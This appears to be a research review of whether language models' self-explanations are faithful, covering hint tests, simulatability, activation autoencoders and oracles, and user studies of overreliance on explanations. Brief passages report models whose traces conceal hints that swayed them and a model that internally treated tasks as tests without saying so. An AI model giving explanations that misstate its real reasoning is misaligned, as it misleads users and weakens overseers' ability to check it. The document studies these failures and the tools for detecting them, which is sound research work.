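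In later experiments, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note suggesting that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the note evidently made the difference, so a faithful trace should mention it. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that when reasoning models used a hint, their traces mentioned it only 1 to 20% of the time. The paper also reports a 2026 study by Young, which tested 12 openly available models and found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. A model's training predicted its score better than its size did.

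These ranges don't show that traces improved in a year, since the studies used different models and may have counted faithful traces differently. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 result in the opposite direction, in which training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. This makes sense, because such training rewards a false account of the model's reasoning as much as a true one if both lead to the same answer.

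Hint tests can show that a trace omits something important, but a trace that mentions the hint may still be wrong about everything else. The tests are also becoming less useful because planted hints mislead newer models less often, which leaves researchers with fewer cases to examine.

### Whether a self-explanation helps predict the model

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They propose a test based on this idea that does not rely on tricking the model. Their observers are other language models, so the results don't show what a person would learn.

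The researchers gave 18 models written descriptions of cases from seven datasets. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and others concerned heart disease, staff leaving a company and moral dilemmas. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. They then picked a similar case from the same dataset, usually a real record, that differed in at most two features, such as age and occupation. Five other models predicted the original model's answer to the new case, once without its explanation of the original case and once with it.

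The score is called normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictors get 70 of 100 new cases right without explanations and 80 with them. They could have gained at most 30 cases and they gained 10, so NSG is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative score means they misled the predictors.

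Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The benefit depended heavily on the subject, averaging 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Using reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users led to the same conclusion.

Between about 5 and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although a user who had read the explanation would have expected it to continue.

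Even if a self-explanation helps with prediction, the model may not have described itself, because any sensible commentary on the case might help. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each self-explanation with one written by another model, from a different family, that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
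| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, even when the other explainer was a stronger model. Some of the advantage may come from the models' access to their own reasoning traces. But the Gemma models don't produce traces and still had a small advantage, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of introspection.

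The table also shows that little of the benefit requires introspection. Explanations from outsiders, which knew only the case and the answer, provided roughly 90% of it. The remaining advantage of 2 to 4 points is consistent with privileged access, but the objection about similarity applies here too. A model from another family may weigh education against occupation differently, and so describe its own weighting instead of the target's.

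An explanation can also predict a model's decisions well while naming the wrong cause. The refusal letter blamed low income when the model had relied on postcode. If poorer applicants mostly live in the postcodes the model marks down, that explanation will still improve predictions for most of them. It will fail only for applicants with low incomes in favoured postcodes or high incomes in the others, and an average over thousands of cases can hide those failures.

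### Training a model on measurements of itself

If models don't reliably describe their own workings, developers might train them to do so. But it is hard to know which descriptions to reward, because nobody has a record of the true reasons. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by asking only questions that an experiment on the target model can answer.

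The researchers train explainers on three kinds of question. The first is about features, which are patterns in the activations that respond to particular content. For a pattern that is active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The second is about what happens when researchers replace part of the model's internal activity. They run the model on "Paris is the capital of", insert activations from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the answer changes from France to Italy. The third is about hints in the prompt. Researchers remove "Hint: B" from a question and record whether the model's answer changes.

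The explainer starts as either a copy of the target model or a different model. Li and colleagues train it on questions paired with measured results, so that it learns to state the results in words, and then test it on new questions. The table shows how often explainers of the model Qwen3-8B got the whole answer right, including the new output.

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hints |
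|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The hint made a difference in about half the cases, but the untrained model predicted a difference only 8.6% of the time. Training corrected most of this omission, which researchers had already found in reasoning traces.

The trained copy of Qwen3-8B also beat the trained Llama model, and Li and colleagues interpret this as privileged access. But their results on features suggest that the explainer doesn't have to be the same model as the target. When the target was Llama-3.1-8B, a trained copy of it scored 76.2 out of 100, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Li and colleagues suggest that explainers do well when their activations resemble the target's. This may not matter to a lender, since an accurate explainer is useful whether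 or not it is explaining itself.

The training leaves the target model unchanged, so the trained copy explains the model as it was before that training. More importantly, the copy's accuracy on one kind of question doesn't establish its accuracy on others. An explainer that is right about hints 83% of the time may still be wrong about why a lender's model refused someone. It would need training and testing on measurements from loan decisions. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes uses, people must always check these descriptions with more rigorous methods.

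Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried a simpler version. They asked models to judge whether a short text was positive or negative and to name the word that mattered most. They counted an answer as faithful if blanking out that word changed the judgement. For the larger of their two models, 14.0% of answers were faithful before training and 25.5% after.

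The trained model's score still looks poor, but it was close to the best possible with one word. Blanking out the most influential word that Doi and colleagues could find changed the judgement only about 30% of the time. In "a dull, boring film", for example, either adjective alone would make the text negative, so removing one changes nothing. A failed removal test therefore doesn't always mean that the explanation was false, since the model may have had more than one sufficient reason.

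### Turning activations into text and back

The methods so far check a statement against the model's behaviour or against a planned experiment. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, aim to describe whatever an activation contains without anyone having to choose a question. They work like this:

1. Researchers run the target model on a text and copy its activation at one token.
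2. A second model, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original list of numbers.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer.

Both the verbalizer and the reconstructor start from the target model. Before the main training, they train on summaries written by another Claude model. Without this step, the verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received an activation as input.

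Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the fraction explained is 0.7. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions capture something that affects behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the description suggested it was preparing to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, changed related words too, and rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited version. They then added the difference between these two activations to the model's own. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with a rhyme that fitted the edit.

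Yet many individual statements are false. For a text about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the verbalizer produced the false statement that the text mentioned a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every sentence is true, because the reconstructor only needs clues to the numbers, and the name of a Joseon chronicle is a good clue that the text concerns Korean royal history. A false statement can therefore be rewarded for suggesting roughly the right subject. An unhelpful one may reduce the reward only slightly, because the reconstructor can learn to ignore it.

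Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one statement at a time. Deleting true statements damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant statements did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. These differences held only on average and were too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

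They could check these statements because they had the text in front of them. They had no similar record for checking statements about what the model was planning or suspecting, which are the ones people most want to know about. Another reason for care is that the researchers produced the practice summaries by asking Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in the text, so the verbalizer learned early on to write plausible accounts of a model's thoughts. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that don't.

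The method is most convincing when other evidence agrees. Anthropic used it to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers examined the descriptions of 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any of them referred to a test. On 10 of 16 sets of test problems, more than 5% of responses showed such signs, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The signs became less common when the researchers made the problems more realistic, as expected if they were genuine. But on one set, the model mentioned the test more often than the descriptions did, so the method can also miss cases.

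### Asking activations a question

An autoencoder's explanation might leave out what a user wants to know. Activation oracles are models that take another model's activations, along with a user's question in ordinary language, and write an answer. *Activation Oracles* reports that they could reveal information that training had put into a model, such as a secret word, even when it appeared nowhere in the text. On all four tasks, they matched or beat other methods that look inside models, and they had the best overall result on three.

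Asking an oracle questions is convenient, but the wording of a question can help it guess a plausible answer. If someone asks whether the model thought the user was Russian, the oracle can answer yes because the question suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers found such errors harder to spot than an autoencoder's, but their basic training method may have made the errors more common.

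Barez and colleagues describe two findings that should lower expectations of these tools. In one study, AI agents with activation oracles and similar tools predicted how a model would behave in changed situations no better than agents that only read the transcript. Another showed that a system could pass standard tests of activation readers without access to the target model's internals, so an oracle that passes such a test may have inferred the answer from the surrounding text.

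### Checking the reason for a refused loan

Suppose the lender's model is a language model that tells the applicant low income was the main reason. The lender could check this claim in several ways, and each would establish something different.

| Check | What a good result would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Change the income and run the model again | Income affected this decision | Whether something else mattered more |
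| Measure NSG over many applications | The model's explanations usually help predict its decisions | Whether this explanation is true |
| Test a trained explainer on new measurements | It is usually right about this kind of question | Its answers to other kinds of question |
| Rebuild an activation from its description | The description as a whole carries much of what the activation contains | Whether any one sentence is true, or affected the decision |
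| Put the question to an activation oracle | There may be something worth testing | Whether the oracle only guessed |

Only the first check directly tests a claim about this applicant, and it takes the least work. It works best when the explanation makes a precise prediction. If the model's explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have led to approval, the lender's software can rerun the application with that figure before the applicant sees the message. It can check every such claim in a longer conversation the same way. It can't check a statement like "I considered your circumstances as a whole", because no change to the application would prove it wrong.

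## Whether conversation improves understanding of the model

A conversational explainer is called grounded if it gets its answers from tests on the target model, instead of leaving a language model's claims to be checked afterwards. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, introduced a grounded explainer for models that classify rows of a table, where each row might describe a patient or a loan applicant.

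### From a question to a command

TalkToModel answers a question in three steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a command in a small programming language.
2. The program runs the command on the target model and its data.
3. It puts the result into a sentence template that people wrote in advance.

In one example, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what would happen if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. A command selects those patients, adds 10 to each BMI and reruns the model. The reply is that the share of patients predicted to have diabetes would rise from 53.2% to 69.9%. The user can then ask how important BMI is for "the over thirty group", because one command retrieves the last group discussed. Other commands find counterfactuals or look for patterns in the model's mistakes.

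Questions about importance are harder because different methods give different scores. TalkToModel runs several and keeps the one that does best on a test of faithfulness. It makes small random changes to the features that each explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves:

faithfulness = sum, for k = 1 to K, of the average change in the prediction when the top k features change

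K is half the number of features. An explanation that ranks the right features highest should produce larger changes. This selects the best available explanation, which could still be poor.

### Which errors grounding prevents

The main benefit is that the language model can't make up a result, because it only writes the command. It can't write an invalid command either, since the program blocks any word that would break the rules of the programming language.

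But the language model can write a valid command that answers the wrong question. Suppose the refused applicant asks what would have happened with no missed payments and £4,000 less debt. The debt would be £8,000 and the score 60 + 4 − 16 = 48, which is still a refusal. If the language model sets the debt *to* £4,000 instead of reducing it *by* £4,000, the score is 56 and TalkToModel wrongly reports an approval. Its templates repeat the conditions it tested, so a careful reader could notice the mistake.

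Such mistakes were common in tests. The best version produced exactly the right command for 76.8% of questions about diabetes, 66.4% about reoffending and 63.5% about credit. Accuracy fell to 24.1–51.2% on questions that combined commands in ways missing from its training. Newer language models can choose among tools without special training, but they also make mistakes. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports that a system built on GPT-5.1 chose a suitable tool for 83 of the 100 user questions checked.

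Later systems differ in how much they let the language model write about the result. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a strict design for medical use. The language model chooses a function and describes what it is about to do, but never receives the result, which the program displays through a template. This keeps patient records away from the company that runs the language model and prevents the language model from misreporting the result. However, the language model can't help a user who doesn't understand the result.

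*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to explaining language models. The system sends each question to a tool that displays the model's internal activity, tests the model for bias or searches the research literature. Another language model then explains the tool's output, and it can misdescribe an accurate measurement. If the user asks how a model handles the word "she" but gives no example, the system writes a sentence to test, and the result may not hold for other sentences.

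Templates may be safer, but in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), members of the public did better on a planning task with explanations worded by a language model than with template ones. The experiment used only one planning problem, so the advantage may not extend to others.

### Finding an answer with the tool open

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard that offers similar analyses. They asked 45 health workers, nearly all with little or no knowledge of machine learning, ten multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. Each person answered half the questions using TalkToModel and half using the dashboard.

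| Health workers | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Questions they felt able to answer | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Correct answers among those | 66.1% | 91.8% |

Multiplying the rows gives the share of all questions answered correctly, which was about 49% with the dashboard and 79% with TalkToModel. People were also about twice as fast with TalkToModel. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer these, they had to open the right tab, select the patient and rank the features. TalkToModel did all this in response to one sentence.

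This is good evidence that conversation helps people find facts about a model. It is only weak evidence of what participants learned, because they had the tool open while they answered. Someone could look up all ten answers and still be unable to predict the model's output for the next patient.

Barbu and colleagues also compared chat with a dashboard, using the same heart disease model and explanation methods in both. Their five participants had no clear preference, and the three interviewed wanted a tool that combined the two. Five people are too few to show which works better.

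### Loan decisions before and after advice

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) studied how people use such tools to make decisions. Each of 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven facts about each applicant. They first decided alone, then saw the target model's prediction and could change their minds. The researchers chose cases so that the model was right on seven of the ten. In a pilot without AI advice, people were right on about six.

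A control group saw only the prediction. The other four groups could also consult five kinds of explanation:

- a chart of how one feature generally affects predictions
- Shapley values for the features of this applicant
- a counterfactual
- a what-if tool for changing the applicant's details
- the path through a decision tree that led to the prediction

One group saw these explanations on a dashboard. A second used a chat in which they chose questions from buttons and menus. A third used the same chat with added prompts that compared the explanations with the features participants had relied on in their first decision. The fourth could type anything to an assistant built on GPT-4, which chose an explanation and wrote about the result.

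| Average per person | Control | Dashboard | Button chat | Button chat with prompts | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were right | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to the model's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

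He and colleagues expected chat to improve understanding and trust more than the dashboard would. They write in their abstract that it can, but their tests showed no reliable difference in understanding or trust between the dashboard and the two button chats. All three groups found the system more understandable and predictable than the control group did. The explanations had no reliable effect on people's general trust in the system or their view of its competence.

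People who used the language-model chat did worse on the one objective measure of understanding. Participants named the three features that had most influenced their own decisions, and He and colleagues compared these answers with the model's Shapley values. The chat group's answers matched significantly less well than those of the other three groups given explanations. But this is an odd test of understanding, because someone who knew exactly how the model worked and disagreed with it would score badly.

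The clearest result is in the last row of the table: people with any kind of explanation were much more likely to abandon a right answer for the model's wrong one. Those with the language-model chat kept only 11% of these right answers, significantly less than the 29% kept by those with the dashboard. Explanations also led people to correct some of their own mistakes, but only the button chat did this reliably better than the control. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, and final accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups.

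Factors other than fluent wording may have contributed to the 11%. The researchers recruited the language-model group later, as a follow-up to the experiment they had registered in advance. This group also looked at different explanations, opening the general charts 3.6 times on average, compared with about 14 times in the button chats. Some people asked the assistant whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy, so they may have treated it as a second adviser. Each person also saw only three wrong predictions, so individual scores are very rough.

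### Whether people had an illusion of understanding

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth. To show this, they would have needed to compare how well participants thought they understood the model with how well they actually understood it. But participants rated their understanding only once, at the end, and never had to explain the model or predict its output on a new case.

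The correlations also do not settle whether a false sense of understanding caused the overreliance. People who felt that the explanations had helped them understand the important features were less likely to keep their correct answers (a correlation of −0.29), which fits this explanation. But people who scored higher on the objective measure of understanding were also less likely to keep theirs (−0.30). If a false sense of understanding were the cause, real understanding should have offered some protection, though the objective measure may partly reflect agreement with the model.

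The data fit the illusion, but they also fit a simpler explanation. People may have sensed that the model was better at the task than they were and deferred to it without believing they understood it. A person who accepted every prediction would have been right 70% of the time, which is better than the average in any group.

### A test without the assistant

Testing people after taking the explainer away is a better way to find out what they have learned. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* with 42 people who predicted hourly bike rentals from facts such as the weather and the time of day. The researchers deliberately trained the model being explained on too little data, so it made some strange predictions, such as more rentals in high winds.

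Everyone saw charts of how each feature affected the model's predictions. One group could also ask a language-model assistant about them, and the other had a fixed list of questions and answers. Participants practised on 16 cases, with feedback after each. They then made predictions for new cases and answered questions about the model without feedback or help.

| | Chat | Fixed questions and answers | Comparison |
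|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about how the model works | 50% right | 47% right | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about where the model goes wrong | 34% right | 31% right | 17% by guessing |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model alone |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues say they would not expect a much larger sample to change this, because the differences were so small. That is too confident, because their figures imply a 95% confidence interval for chat's effect on understanding of about 9 percentage points worse to 15 points better. Chat could also have reduced prediction error by about 10 rentals or increased it by about 15. Participants beat the model by only about 21 rentals, so an effect of either size would matter. The experiment makes a very large benefit from chat unlikely but doesn't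 rule out much else.

The experiment also had no group without help, so the two kinds of help may have worked equally well or not at all. People could have beaten the model because of the feedback or because they already knew that few people cycle in a gale. They also made only modest use of the help, which limited how much an assistant could teach them.

### Telling a language model to check understanding

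Perhaps the assistant should ask more of the questions. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model would monitor and scaffold, as in co-construction theory, when told to. The 277 participants spent up to 15 minutes learning about sleep, black holes or the board game Quarto from Llama 3.1, an openly available model. Some used a version instructed only to explain the topic. The others used a version whose instructions also defined monitoring and scaffolding and told it to use both.

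With the longer instructions, the model tested people's knowledge more often and gave shorter replies, while users sent more messages and did more of the explaining. Users rated this version 4.1 out of 5 for co-constructive behaviour, compared with 3.7 for the other version.

They did not learn more than people who had the plain version. On 14 questions about the topic, they averaged 74.6%, compared with 75.1% for the plain-version group. On five questions about applying what they had learned, they averaged 69.5%, compared with 67.0%, but the difference was not reliable. Self-rated understanding rose by about 1.3 points on a five-point scale in both groups.

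One reason may be that the model was better at asking questions than at using the answers. Fichtel and colleagues found 14 conversations with the longer instructions in which a user showed confusion, and measured how hard the model's text was to read before and after. The text became about 15% easier to read for sleep and 14% easier for black holes, but 38% harder for Quarto. The changes varied widely across these few conversations.

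The averages may also hide a benefit for some people. With the longer instructions, more people scored either very well or very badly. People who explained more of the topic themselves tended to score higher, but that may be because those who already understood it had more to say.

This is a larger and more direct test of adaptive explanation than SNAPE-PM's, which used simulated users. But the model tested is now old, and newer ones may scaffold better. None of the topics was an AI model, so the result is only indirect evidence of whether conversation helps people understand one.

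### What people add to an explanation

In all these experiments, the user could draw a false conclusion from a true answer. Xuan and colleagues studied how this happens by interviewing nine people with no training in machine learning. The target model was a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time: a chart of feature importance, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. An ICE curve shows how one applicant's score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same.

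For each explanation, the researchers asked participants which features had mattered most, whether a feature had raised or lowered the score, what would happen if it increased, and how the applicant could reach a score of 50. No single explanation contained the answers to all four questions. Participants usually read correctly what an explanation showed, but when the answer was missing, they rarely said so. Instead, they assumed something about how the explanation worked and based their answer on that.

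All nine, for example, judged a feature's importance from the steepness or shape of its ICE curve. The refused loan shows why that fails. Each £1,000 of income adds 2 points to the score and each £1,000 of debt removes 2, so the two lines are equally steep. But the applicant scored 24 points lower than the successful borrower because of income and only 12 points lower because of debt.

Seven of the nine assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones. Four thought the importance chart showed which way to change a feature. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". This is a mistake because a high value can also contribute negatively, as with the refused applicant's missed payments.

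Xuan and colleagues call these explanations leaky, a term from software engineering, where an abstraction leaks if people need to know the details it was supposed to hide. An ICE curve shows someone what happens if income rises, but it leaks when they want to know how much income mattered, because they then need to know how the curve was made.

### Why more explanations did not help

Xuan and colleagues supplied the missing information by putting all three explanations, which together answered every question, on one dashboard. But participants tended to stick with a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. One participant had ranked the features from the ICE curves, found that the importance chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. Another could not make sense of the importance chart and ignored it.

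The researchers then gave people a conversational explainer that, like TalkToModel, matched each question with a suitable explanation. People found the right information more easily but often kept their mistaken beliefs. After reading about feature importance, one participant still thought that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones. The explainer had answered the question but had not said why the first explanation could not answer it.

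Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they reveal a weakness in the TalkToModel design. A user who asks which feature matters most while looking at an ICE curve may mistakenly think the curve contains the answer. An explainer that treats the question only as a request for another chart will miss that misunderstanding.

### Stating what an explanation can't tell

The Explanation Navigator is designed to correct users' false beliefs as well as answer their questions. It has a written record of what each explanation is for, how the software produces it, and what users can't conclude from it. When a user asks something that the current explanation can't answer, the Navigator tells them so, gives the reason, and shows an explanation that can. The design draws on research finding that people revise a false belief more readily when they learn both why it is wrong and what is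 right.

Xuan and colleagues tested it with 316 people, each of whom saw either importance charts or ICE curves. One group got only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. A second used a chat that stated the explanation's limits, and a third used the full Navigator. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chat. The explanation didn't contain the answers to six of the questions, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people chose it for those six.

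| Explanation | Explanation only | Chat that states limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These gains are large and lasted at least until the chat was gone. But only the two chat groups read sample questions and instructions to find out what the explanation could and could not show. They also spent about six minutes longer on the study. The instructions and extra time may account for some of their advantage over the first group.

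Participants also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. For importance charts, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% with the explanation alone to 80.4% with the Navigator. The comparison between the two chats is fairer, because both groups had the same instructions and took about the same time. Adding a second explanation raised recognition of the limits by 16 percentage points for importance charts and 26 for ICE curves.

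The large test had no group with an ordinary conversational explainer, so the evidence that the Navigator improves on one comes from comparing it with the interviews. Even with the Navigator, people failed to recognise more than a third of the questions they could not answer. The test measured whether people understood an explanation, not whether they could predict what the model would do.

A similar explainer could tell the loan applicant who concluded that the lender has a minimum income that the £45,000 was one change that would have been enough in this case, not a rule for everyone. It could then show the approved applicant who earned £23,000 and had no debts or missed payments. This might well correct the belief, but the large test did not include counterfactuals.

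## Whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

A loan officer who understands every explanation still has to decide which of the target model's decisions to reverse. An explanation helps if it leads the officer to reject more of the wrong decisions without rejecting many more of the right ones. Two large sets of experiments gave conflicting results on whether explanations do this.

### Highlighted words and law school questions

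Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies where explanations seemed to improve people's decisions, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy, the AI reached 87.0%, and people with the AI's help reached 74.6%. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their scores, even an explanation that tells them nothing.

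Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation, which was either highlighting on the influential words in a review or a short written argument for a logic question.

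On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than either alone. When the software also highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer, accuracy was 88%, which was not reliably different. Explanations did not reliably improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

This flat result combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer made better decisions when the AI was right and worse ones when it was wrong. The explanations were unlikely to expose a mistake. If a review opened with praise and ended with a complaint, someone who saw the praise highlighted could easily stop reading there. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option in the same concise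 style, so the arguments for wrong answers were as polished as those for right ones.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, highlighting the words behind its answer improved people's accuracy by 5%. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people working alone got these reviews right. Participants also found out after each review whether they were right, so they may have learned from a few obvious AI mistakes to rely on it less.

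### A path through a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested explanations that made mistakes easy to see. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, that path went through a wall.

The drawn path made no reliable difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 × 50. Solving a maze that size is laborious, whereas following a line and checking whether it crosses a wall is fairly easy.

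The researchers then wrote the same path beside the maze as a list of steps, such as "left, up, right". People accepted more wrong suggestions with the written directions than with the drawn path, and about as many as with no explanation. In an exploratory test, the drawn path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Fifteen people each saw three wrong suggestions marked this way, and none of them accepted any.

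Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is avoidable and depends partly on whether people decide that checking is worth the effort.

Mazes are a favourable case for explanations because a complete path to the exit proves that the answer is right, and anyone can see if the path crosses a wall. Loan decisions can't be proved right this way, because nobody knows in advance whether an applicant will repay. But an explanation can still give a loan officer something to check. If it shows that the applicant lost 20 points for two missed payments, the officer can look up the payment record and may find that one of the payments arrived on time.

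### What a check is worth

The two sets of results are compatible if an explanation can change both the effort of checking and the user's belief about how often the system is wrong. The simple rule for when to check an answer, which compared the chance and cost of an error with the cost of checking, assumed that a check always finds the error. Without that assumption, a check is worth roughly

chance that the answer is wrong × chance that checking catches the error × cost of the error

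Suppose an undetected error costs $1, 20% of answers are wrong, and checking catches 90% of errors. Checking an answer then saves an average of 18 cents (0.20 × 0.90 × $1). If the check takes 25 cents' worth of the user's time, the user is better off accepting every answer and losing an average of 20 cents on each.

If an explanation cuts the cost of checking to 10 cents, checking becomes worthwhile, and the average loss falls to 12 cents (10 cents for the check and 2 cents for the errors it misses). But the same explanation may also sound so sensible that the user comes to believe only 5% of answers are wrong. The user then values a check at only 0.05 × 0.90 × $1 = 4.5 cents, so they skip it and lose an average of 20 cents per answer instead of the 5 cents they expected.

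| Cost of a check | User believes 20% of answers are wrong | User believes 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | Accepts without checking | Accepts without checking |
| 10 cents | Checks | Accepts without checking |
| 3 cents | Checks | Checks |

The blue line in the maze belongs in the bottom row, because it made checking so easy that even a trusting user would do it. The arguments for the law school questions helped much less with checking, because a reader still had to work through the logic of the question and now also had a plausible case for one of the options.

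An explanation can also affect the chance of catching an error. A user whose only check is to read an argument for the answer might catch one error in five. If the system is wrong 20% of the time and catching an error saves $1, that check is worth 0.20 × 0.20 × $1 = 4 cents per answer, even to someone who knows the exact error rate.

The maze experiments support this account's claims about effort and reward. They provide less evidence about belief, because Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting the results. They called the system "the AI" (Bansal and colleagues called theirs Marvin), described its answers as suggestions, and gave no feedback during the main task.

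### Judging answers that people could not check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge a language model's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, so they had almost no way to check the answers. Each participant saw eight problems, four of which the model had answered wrongly, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

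Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Another also saw R1's reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of it. The fourth saw an explanation that a different model had written afterwards to support the answer. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

It is possible to work out how often each group accepted wrong answers from the share of all answers that the group judged right and the share of right answers that it accepted. Because exactly half the answers were right,

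share judged right = ½ × right answers accepted + ½ × wrong answers accepted

and therefore

wrong answers accepted = 2 × share judged right − right answers accepted

For the supporting explanation, this gives 2 × 66.0 − 74.0 = 58.0%. The table shows the same calculation for every group, and the results match the rates that Palod and colleagues report.

| Shown with the answer | All answers judged right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
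|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Supporting explanation | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

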